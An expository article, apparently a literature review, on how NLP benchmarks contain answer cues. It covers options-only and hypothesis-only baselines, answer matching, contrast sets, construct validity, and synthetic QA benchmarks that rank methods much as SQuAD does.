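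They then tested three explanations for the scores. The first was that the models had memorised the test questions. The team restored each question but made the options indistinguishable, for example by printing the right answer four times, so only a model that remembered the letter of the right option could beat chance. The models beat chance in only one case, and barely. This is good evidence against exact memorisation, but a model might remember the wording of an answer without its letter.

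Another possibility was that the models judged each option by itself and did not compare them. To test this, the team showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. They converted the replies into a score for each four-option question:

- 1/4 if the model accepted none of the options
- 0 if it accepted some options but not the right one
- 1/*k* if it accepted *k* options, including the right one

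On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four together. Balepur and colleagues infer that the models partly rely on relations between the options, such as one even number among three odd ones. On HellaSwag, however, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. Some of the gap on ARC and MMLU may also arise because the scoring loses information. A model that finds all four options unlikely, but one slightly less so, gets 1/4 when it sees them separately and could get full marks by choosing from the complete list.

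The last explanation was that a model could infer the missing question from the options. Each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as answering directly from the options, and on HellaSwag it gave higher accuracy for three of the four models. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did worse with a random question from the test set, so their own questions contained some useful information.

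Some of the guessed questions were close to the originals. One ARC question describes companies that cut down trees without replanting and asks how this might affect people who need boards. From the options alone, a model came up with a question about high demand for lumber and a low supply of trees. Balepur and colleagues read 50 cases in which Llama 2 had reached the right answer on ARC by first guessing the question. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and 42% of those 43 questions had the same meaning as the original.

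Most of the benefit came from these close matches. In a separate sample of 100 ARC questions, Llama 2 guessed 28 questions that matched the original and 57 that were answerable but different. A person who answered the different ones scored 29.3% on average, little better than chance. Guessing the question therefore explains part of the models' success, but Balepur and colleagues leave open how much of the rest comes from artifacts.

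### Training on the options

To find cues that prompting might miss, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on each benchmark's training set if there was one. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test questions and scored it on the other half.

Since the number of options varies, the last column of the table corrects for guessing. It gives (score − chance) / (100% − chance), which is the proportion of questions the model would have to answer correctly without guessing to get its score, if it guessed the rest at random. This differs from the share recovered, which can't be calculated without a full-input score.

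| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

TruthfulQA v2 has only two options, so neither can be the odd one out, but its true and false answers still differ in other ways. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to fix HellaSwag's faults. When prompted with only the options, models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better on GoldenSwag. Evidently, a filter based on prompting can leave behind cues that a model can learn to use through training. Training also raised Qwen3-4B's options-only score on MMLU-Pro from 23% to 41%.

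The high score on MMLU-Pro may be due to GPT-4 Turbo having written the extra options that brought the number per question from four to ten. More options should have made guessing harder, but after the correction, the options reveal more of the answers in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. Chandak and colleagues also got 61% on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model had written all the questions and options. They conclude that the growing use of model-written options is making the problem worse. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it agrees with the earlier result for HellaSwag, whose wrong options also came from a model.

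Some of these scores may reflect knowledge instead of style, particularly on TruthfulQA, where an option can be true or false whatever the question is. But DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model, did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag, which suggests that the cues there are fairly simple. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, DeBERTa failed to learn the task.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this test, like other partial-input tests, doesn't show that models use the cues when they see the full input. They argue that choosing an answer is a different task from producing one, and that people mostly use language models to produce answers.

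### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues therefore recommend answer matching:

1. The model under test receives the question without the options and writes its own answer.
2. A second model receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

The second model doesn't have to be able to solve the problem, so its task is easier than that of a "judge" model, which must determine whether an answer is correct without a reference.

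To compare grading methods, they used Scott's π, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the proportion of answers on which two graders agree. *P*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance, calculated from how often each grader marks an answer correct. If these rates are *p* and *q*, then

*P*ₑ = ((*p* + *q*) / 2)² + (1 − (*p* + *q*) / 2)²

If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts every answer is right 70% of the time. But *P*ₑ is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so π is about −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

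They first graded Qwen2.5-7B's answers to difficult mathematics problems, which a program can check reliably. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Asking about each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
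| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, with a reference | 0.98 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The models with a reference graded the same written answers as the program did, while the multiple-choice results came from a fresh attempt at each problem. Inconsistency between attempts would lower the agreement even if the options contained no cues. But it can't explain all of the disagreement, because in 85% of the disagreements the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer.

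Two of the paper's authors hand-graded responses to questions with answers in ordinary language, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Recent models that were given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. The human graders also relied on the reference answers, so this shows that models can compare responses with reference answers well, but not that the reference answers are right.

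Without options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 percentage points, and the best models in the 2025 study got about 60%. Several of OpenAI's smaller chat models moved up the rankings, while some open models, such as a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, moved down. Shortcuts may not explain all of these changes, since options also help a model notice mistakes and recognize what kind of answer is expected.

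Answer matching costs about as much as multiple choice, or less, because models write longer responses when they are given options. They often solve the problem first and then, if their answer isn't on the list, try again or check each option in turn. Across 17 models, these longer responses cost more than the extra step of comparing answers.

Answer matching has other limits. Many questions make sense only with their options, and many have several acceptable answers. Removing such questions cut the datasets by more than half and left relatively few about law, psychology and history. A model might also get credit for a vague answer, or for listing several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this, but they suggest also publishing multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only under answer matching would look suspicious. Answer matching also does not remove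 cues in the question itself.

### How common are shortcuts in current benchmarks?

A question can be sound even if a model answers it correctly from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling. In the second case, it has more or less answered the original question.

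Their tool tries to separate these cases. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut if the models, by majority vote, find the right answer but not the right question. A language model judges whether the guessed question matches the real one, and its judgments agreed with those of humans 82% of the time.

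Balepur and colleagues ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. On the original TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of questions correctly from the options alone, but only 6% of the questions counted as having a shortcut. (Qwen3-4B's 83% was on the two-option version.) The share with a shortcut was a little over a fifth for SocialIQA, 31% for HellaSwag and 12% for MMLU. In a further comparison of revised benchmarks, it was 34% for GoldenSwag and 12% for MMLU-Pro.

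These rates include lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least two of them are right is

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ ≈ 16%

so luck alone could account for MMLU's 12%. With ten options, the same calculation gives only about 3%, so MMLU-Pro's 12% is harder to dismiss. The equal rates therefore hide a difference between the two benchmarks, in the same direction as the one Chandak and colleagues found.

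Balepur and colleagues found that shortcuts had no consistent effect on accuracy when models saw the full questions. The ten models they tested scored 77% overall, both on questions with a shortcut and on questions without one. On TruthfulQA, the models did worse on questions with a shortcut (60% against 78%), and on SuperGPQA they did better (53% against 47%).

However, the comparison group may hide an effect, because it includes questions that the models answered from the options after correctly guessing the question, and these are likely to be easy. When Balepur and colleagues instead grouped questions only by whether the models could answer them from the options alone, accuracy with the full question was much higher for those they could answer. That result is also ambiguous, because a question about a well-known fact is easier to answer whether or not the model sees the question.

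Removing the questions with shortcuts changed no model's average score by more than half a percentage point and left the ranking of the ten models the same. The models' scores ranged from 53% to 88%, so small distortions were unlikely to reorder them. Comparing models with similar scores would be a more sensitive test.

Badly written questions had a clearer effect. The tool also checks questions against 19 rules educators use for writing exam questions. Some of these rules concern cues in the options. For example, options should be similar in length and all fit the grammar of the question. Models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. Without the badly written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the ranking less.

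Attempts to repair benchmarks have had mixed results. In GoldenSwag, 43% of questions have options that differ noticeably in length, down from 52% in HellaSwag, but 79% have inconsistent grammar, up from 68%. In MMLU-Pro, 17% of questions have implausible wrong options, compared with 7% in MMLU, and 22% seem to have more than one right answer, compared with 10%. For example, the answer to one question about a change in atomic number is "zero", but a language model added "does not change" as a wrong option. When Balepur and colleagues asked three recent models to rewrite faulty TruthfulQA questions, more than half of the rewrites contained a new error.

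### Options that could all be right

Better rules for writing wrong options can reduce the cues. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) gives each wrong option in a reading test a specific role. One is a plausible misreading of the part of the passage that contains the answer, another draws on a different part, and the third sounds plausible but has no support in the passage. Writers may also make three options similar and one different, as long as each type of option, including the right answer, is the different one equally often.

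A RoBERTa model that saw only the options got 34.7% of questions right on the OneStopQA dataset, compared with 40.0% on RACE's exam questions. OneStopQA has only 486 distinct questions, so the model had fewer examples to learn patterns from. But people who saw the questions and options without the passage also did worse on OneStopQA (31.9%) than on RACE (39.3%).

*Possible Stories* has several questions for each set of options, and the right option can change with the question. Crowdworkers wrote alternative endings to each story, and in separate tasks they were asked to write questions that only one of four endings would answer. In one story, Cindy puts up a short fence to protect her vegetables from groundhogs. The right ending is that something still eats the vegetables if the question is what would happen if there were other hungry animals, but it is a good harvest if the question is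 about the best outcome for Cindy's crops.

A model that sees only the endings must give the same answer to both questions. Given the dataset's counts of questions and different right answers per story, even a perfect strategy based only on the options could get only about half of the questions right. In practice, models score far below that. The table compares results for DeBERTa-large, trained separately for each type of input, on four datasets with four options per question. QuAIL and CosmosQA are reading comprehension datasets.

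| Dataset | Full input | Options only | Share recovered, options only | Question and options, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Stories | 88.5% | 29.1% | 6% | 86.4% |
| QuAIL | 81.7% | 39.6% | 26% | 51.8% |
| RACE | 87.9% | 46.6% | 34% | 60.1% |
| CosmosQA | 87.8% | 57.2% | 51% | 72.5% |

Word counts also suggest that the wording of the options gives away the right answer much more in CosmosQA than in Possible Stories. After the same statistical correction, CosmosQA still had 84 telltale words for the right options, including some from the phrase "none of the above", while Possible Stories had none.

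The last column, however, shows a weakness of Possible Stories. Without the story, DeBERTa loses only about two percentage points, far less than on the other datasets. A reader asked for the best outcome for Cindy's crops can choose the good harvest without knowing about the fence or the groundhogs. One crowdworker complained that it was practically impossible to write questions that adults could not answer without the story.

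## What does a high score show about understanding?

A high score shows that a model can answer other questions like those in the test, but doesn't by itself show that the model understood the text. A high score on partial input is also inconclusive. It shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees the whole example may not use it. Altering the text and checking whether the answers change is more informative than either score.

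### Do models use the cues available to them?

In their 2020 survey, Schlegel and colleagues take a good partial-input score as a sign that models learn to exploit the cues in a dataset. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) consider it hasty to infer from such scores that a model can't reason. They compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. A person who sees only half of each example has to use the giveaways, but one who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly.

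To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI's hypotheses alone and another on both premises and hypotheses. The models scored 70% and 91%, respectively. They then looked for test examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, because they considered these likely to contain cues. They rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label and left the hypotheses unchanged. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

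A model that looked only at the hypothesis would give the same label before and after the edit, so it would be wrong on every edited example whose original it had labelled correctly. The full-input model did much better. Each row of the table covers 50 examples.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
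| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

RoBERTa's average accuracy was 73%, so it usually used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for neutral hypotheses that became entailments under a new premise. The model may still have associated the added details typical of neutral hypotheses with the "neutral" label, even when the new premise confirmed them.

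The word-counting model got only 16% of the edited examples right when it saw both sentences. This suggests that the edits didn't introduce obvious new giveaways, although the score is low partly because Srikanth and Rudinger had chosen some of the examples because that model got the originals right.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* and reached a more mixed conclusion. They replaced the premise with one from a random example, which almost always makes "neutral" the right label, and counted how often a model changed an original answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". For question answering, they paired the question with a random passage and counted how often the model switched to "no answer".

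When given a new premise that had nothing to do with the hypothesis, the 12 models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, the models switched to "no answer" 98% to 99.5% of the time.

This result makes it unlikely that the SQuAD models ignored the passage, but they could still have been matching words. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could do almost perfectly on their test by relying on word overlap, since a random passage shares few words with the question.

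The MultiNLI result also has more than one explanation. Workers wrote each MultiNLI hypothesis for its premise, so the training data contains few unrelated pairs. When Elazar and colleagues added such pairs, the rate at which one model changed its answer rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have needed to learn how to label unrelated sentences. But the added pairs also weakened the link between telltale words and labels, so they could have reduced the model's reliance on those words.

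A model can score higher while relying less on the premise. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 53.7% on MultiNLI and changed its answer 92.9% of the time when the premise changed. With three examples of each label, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but it changed its answer only 62.0% of the time. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised part of the benchmark.

These experiments change the evidence but keep the cues in the hypothesis or question. Xu and Gao did the reverse in their test on agent failures, moving a cue but leaving the error in place. Any change in a model's answer must then come from the cue. They also measured accuracy, because a model can depend on a cue without following it to its new position.

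### What do models do when they can't see the question?

Success on partial inputs may also be less damning when the model can do elaborate reasoning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The models answered with and without seeing the questions, and with and without first writing out their reasoning.

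Reasoning improved accuracy on the full questions in 27 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (the paper's results section counts 25). When models saw only the answer options, it improved accuracy in 15. GPT-5 Mini wrote much longer explanations at its higher reasoning settings, but its options-only accuracy rose only slightly.

On SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks, a few models that answered without reasoning scored about the same whether or not they saw the question. They may have relied on the options in both cases, or the questions may have been too hard for them to use. When the same models reasoned first, the gap between their scores with and without the question widened noticeably, so the question contributed more to their answers.

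Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the models' written explanations, or reasoning traces, for ARC questions where the models saw only the answer options. Some described shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". More often, the models recalled facts about an option, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common, or tried to work out the question. In one trace, the model rejected an option about a food chain because spiders don't eat grass, a fact that a science exam might reasonably test.

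When a model guessed the question and got the right answer, its guess had the same meaning as the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it got the wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%. The models may have seen some of these questions in training, though no guess matched the original wording exactly.

A trace can be a plausible story that has little to do with how the model chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks for this:

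- **Same answers:** The models usually chose the same option with and without reasoning, so writing a trace did not greatly change their behaviour.
- **Predictable answers:** GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time.
- **Altered options:** They changed the options in 42 questions, for example by including the right answer twice or replacing it with nonsense. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

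A justification that a model made up after choosing its answer could pass the first two checks. The third check is harder to pass this way, but it covers few questions, and the alterations were easy to notice. Balepur and colleagues therefore treat the traces as "soft evidence" of how a model might succeed and do not claim that they describe its actual process.

A more direct test is to change an option based on the reasoning in a model's trace. One question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, and the reason in its trace was that everything else belonged in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the new odd one out. In this case, reading the trace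 revealed a real fault in the options and a way to fix it.

### Artifacts that need both parts of the input

Low partial-input scores can also mislead, as Feng and colleagues showed by adding code words to SNLI's premises and hypotheses. With the letters A to F standing for the six words, the labels are:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
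| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column. Someone who sees only an A, for instance, still has three equally likely labels to choose from. If the nine combinations are equally common, the mutual information between either word and the label is

*I*(premise word; label) = *I*(hypothesis word; label) = 0

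while for both words together it is

*I*(both words; label) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

which is all the information needed to identify the label. Feng and colleagues describe a version of the dataset that contains nothing but these nine pairs. A full-input model can still get every example right, without a single sentence to understand.

No real dataset is likely to have such a perfect code, so they also looked for a natural example. They gave a BERT model the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI was 74.6%, compared with 70.1% for the hypothesis alone. The extra word therefore solved about

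(74.6 − 70.1) / (100 − 70.1) ≈ 15%

of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment", but the model given the extra word correctly predicted "contradiction", probably because it had learned that SNLI's premises often describe people smiling at the camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word looks useless to a person. The word may be weak evidence about the scene, since people tend to smile for photographs, but the model still made its prediction without the information that this boy was smiling.

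Using partial-input models to filter a dataset doesn't solve this problem. SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset whose wrong answers were selected because they fooled a group of simple and partial-input models. BERT then solved it easily when it saw the full input. The filter had evidently produced questions that were hard for the filtering models but not for a stronger one, though this doesn't prove that BERT used artifacts. Feng and colleagues add that nobody can list every possible shortcut. A list of all the tests a model needs to pass would amount to a set of rules for solving the task.

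### What would be enough to show understanding?

Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only test is based on the idea that an NLI answer should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger regard this dependence as necessary for real inference, but it is a weak condition, because a model can meet it just by checking whether the hypothesis's words appear in the premise.

In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner and colleagues propose a much stronger condition, postulating that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They consider this sufficient for understanding but not necessary, because there are surely other ways to show understanding. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing's proposal to test machine intelligence through conversation.

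Gardner and colleagues set some limits on "arbitrary" questions. If a passage says that a president visited a country, they would leave a question about that country's population out of a reading test, because answering it requires a fact from outside the passage. They would include questions about how sentences fit together, what a text implies and what its author wanted to achieve. For example, someone who reads that Bill loves Mary and that Mary has just been diagnosed with cancer should be able to infer that Bill will be sad.

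A benchmark can ask only a sample of the possible questions about a text. That sample can be very informative if it represents the whole, but most reading datasets cover a narrow range. Gardner and colleagues say that these datasets mainly test who did what to whom within a sentence. Few questions ask about a text's purpose or a deeper metaphor. Many of the questions can also be answered using shortcuts, so a right answer may not show the ability that the question seems to require.

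Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help. If a model scores 90% on 10,000 independent questions, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. This is a precise estimate of how the model would do on more questions from the same source. It says nothing about questions that the writers never thought to ask, and if the model has learned a shortcut that works throughout the dataset, the estimate includes the shortcut's contribution.

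Bean and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same problem. Students can't use a calculator on AIME, an American exam, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score doesn't predict how it would do on similar problems with larger numbers. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 12.3% took all their questions from readily available datasets, and only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined range of tasks for any of their questions.

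### Changing one detail at a time

An existing test can provide more evidence if researchers write close variations on its questions. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of examples that differ slightly from an original test example, usually in a way that changes the right answer. The researchers wrote the variations by hand, without checking them against a model, to avoid just targeting one model's weaknesses.

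In Perspectrum, one of the datasets, the task is to decide whether an argument supports a position. In the original example, the position is that pupils should wear school uniforms, and the argument is that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate. The right label is "against". The variation keeps the same argument but changes the position to say that schools should ban uniforms, so the right label becomes "for". A model that has learned to associate the argument's wording with "against" will get the second example wrong.

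Gardner and colleagues measured consistency as well as accuracy. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets the original and all of its variations right. In a task with two labels and one variation per original, a model that ignored the altered words would get one example in every pair right, giving it an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero.

The table shows results for seven datasets, with the models scored by accuracy, F1 or exact match depending on the dataset. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples someone else had written.

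| Dataset | What it tests | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency | Change for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – |
| DROP | Reasoning with numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – |
| Quoref | Keeping track of who or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | −6.8 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | −3.0 |
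| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | – |
| IMDb | Whether a film review is favourable | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | −0.4 |
| Perspectrum | Whether an argument supports a position | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | −1.2 |

On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so perhaps almost half of the model's drop came from harder questions. On ROPES, people lost 3.0 points and the model lost 15.2, so harder questions are a less likely explanation there.

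The consistency scores aren't comparable across datasets, because a model has more chances to fail when a contrast set is larger. BoolQ has almost five variations per original question, while IMDb has one. If a model's errors on the IMDb originals and variations were unrelated, it would be consistent 0.938 × 0.842 ≈ 79% of the time. The actual figure is 77.8%, so the consistency score adds little to the two accuracies on IMDb.

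Questions in DROP about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage, so a model can often answer them without working out the dates. When Gardner and colleagues changed the order of events in the passage or question, or swapped the dates, the model's F1 was 47.3, compared with 67.5 on questions with an extra step of reasoning. Extra steps should make a question harder, so the lower score for reordered events suggests that the model had relied on the usual order.

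The models date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But a high score on contrast sets would not prove understanding either. Gardner and colleagues point out that these sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has the intended ability, since nobody can write every possible variation.

### Does the benchmark measure what it claims to?

Psychologists can't measure traits like intelligence and personality directly, so they ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the abstract quality (the "construct") it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues applied this idea in their review of language model benchmarks. They found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About a fifth of the papers didn't define what they were measuring.

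These figures cover papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so they leave out many of the benchmarks that companies publish. They also depend on reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Bean and colleagues illustrate the idea with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The benchmark's creators say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer could be due to either. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling how much each problem requires of each skill. They also note that models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original ones have leaked into training data. They still consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but would want more evidence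 before treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

Comparing benchmarks is another way to check validity. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another, which is called convergent validity, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a latent factor model to express both requirements. In its simplest form, the model is

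score = *λ* × ability + error

where *λ* measures how strongly a benchmark reflects the underlying ability. If the ability and the scores are on a standard scale, and the errors on two benchmarks are unrelated to each other and to the ability, the correlation between the benchmarks is *λ*₁ × *λ*₂. Two benchmarks with a *λ* of 0.9 would therefore have a correlation of 0.81.

However, the formula does not identify the "ability". If two reading benchmarks both reward picking the phrase nearest to the question's words, their scores will agree for that reason, and the agreement will look like convergent validity. To distinguish the two, researchers could compare a reading benchmark with a test that contains nothing to understand.

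### A similar ranking without sentences

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, but their purpose was different: to find out whether methods that did well on SQuAD also did better on other benchmarks. They trained and tested 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 on each of 32 benchmarks separately, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

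SQuAD's ranking was similar to those of other human-written datasets, with a τ of 0.87 for NewsQA, 0.84 for Natural Questions and 0.92 for HotpotQA. The τ was somewhat lower (0.77) for DROP, which requires more arithmetic.

Some agreement between SQuAD and NewsQA was easy to achieve because, on both benchmarks, the ten methods that used pretrained language models all beat the ten that did not. That settles the order of 100 of the 190 possible pairs, so τ would be about 100/190 ≈ 0.53 even if the benchmarks agreed only at chance level on the other 90. The actual τ of 0.87 means that they also agreed on roughly 86% of those 90 pairs, so they ranked fairly similar methods in much the same way.

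Liu and colleagues then made two artificial benchmarks. In the first, FuzzySyntheticQA, each passage is 150 random words, and each question is a garbled copy of part of the passage with one word missing. One passage contains "Pilgrims chop Prosser draftsmanship 203", and the question includes "Pigs corncrake ___ 286 airmanship". The answer is "chop". The passage has no meaning to understand, but a model can find the answer by looking for words similar to those in the question.

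This benchmark ranked the ten methods without pretraining much as SQuAD did, but it ranked the pretrained models differently, and they had no advantage on it. They still had no advantage when real Wikipedia passages replaced the random words, so the lack of sentences was not the only reason.

The second benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, agreed with SQuAD on both groups. Its passages are lists of facts from the Wikidata database, such as "STS-47 orbits completed 126.0". Each question is a fact with a part missing, often worded differently from the passage. One asks how many orbits a "human spaceflight" completed, so a model has to connect this phrase with STS-47, a space shuttle mission. When Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names for people, things and relations, all the methods scored almost perfectly, so the benchmark could no longer separate them.

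Not every artificial benchmark ranked methods as human-written ones did. On bAbI's simple stories, most methods either got nearly everything right or did little better than chance, so the rankings had little in common with SQuAD's. Liu and colleagues conclude that an artificial benchmark ranks methods similarly to human-written ones only if it requires abilities that also help on those, such as recognising paraphrases and overlapping words.

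The improvements weren't peculiar to one dataset, which is good news for anyone who used SQuAD to choose between methods. But the rankings alone can't show what the scores measure. SQuAD may mostly test whether a model can match related words. Or the methods that were best at matching words may also have been best at understanding sentences, in which case the rankings would agree even if SQuAD tested both.

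These results also concern training methods rather than finished models. Liu and colleagues trained a new model with each method on every benchmark, so each model could learn that benchmark's own shortcuts. A ranking shows only which method did better, so SQuAD could have ranked all 20 methods correctly even if none produced a model that understood its passages.
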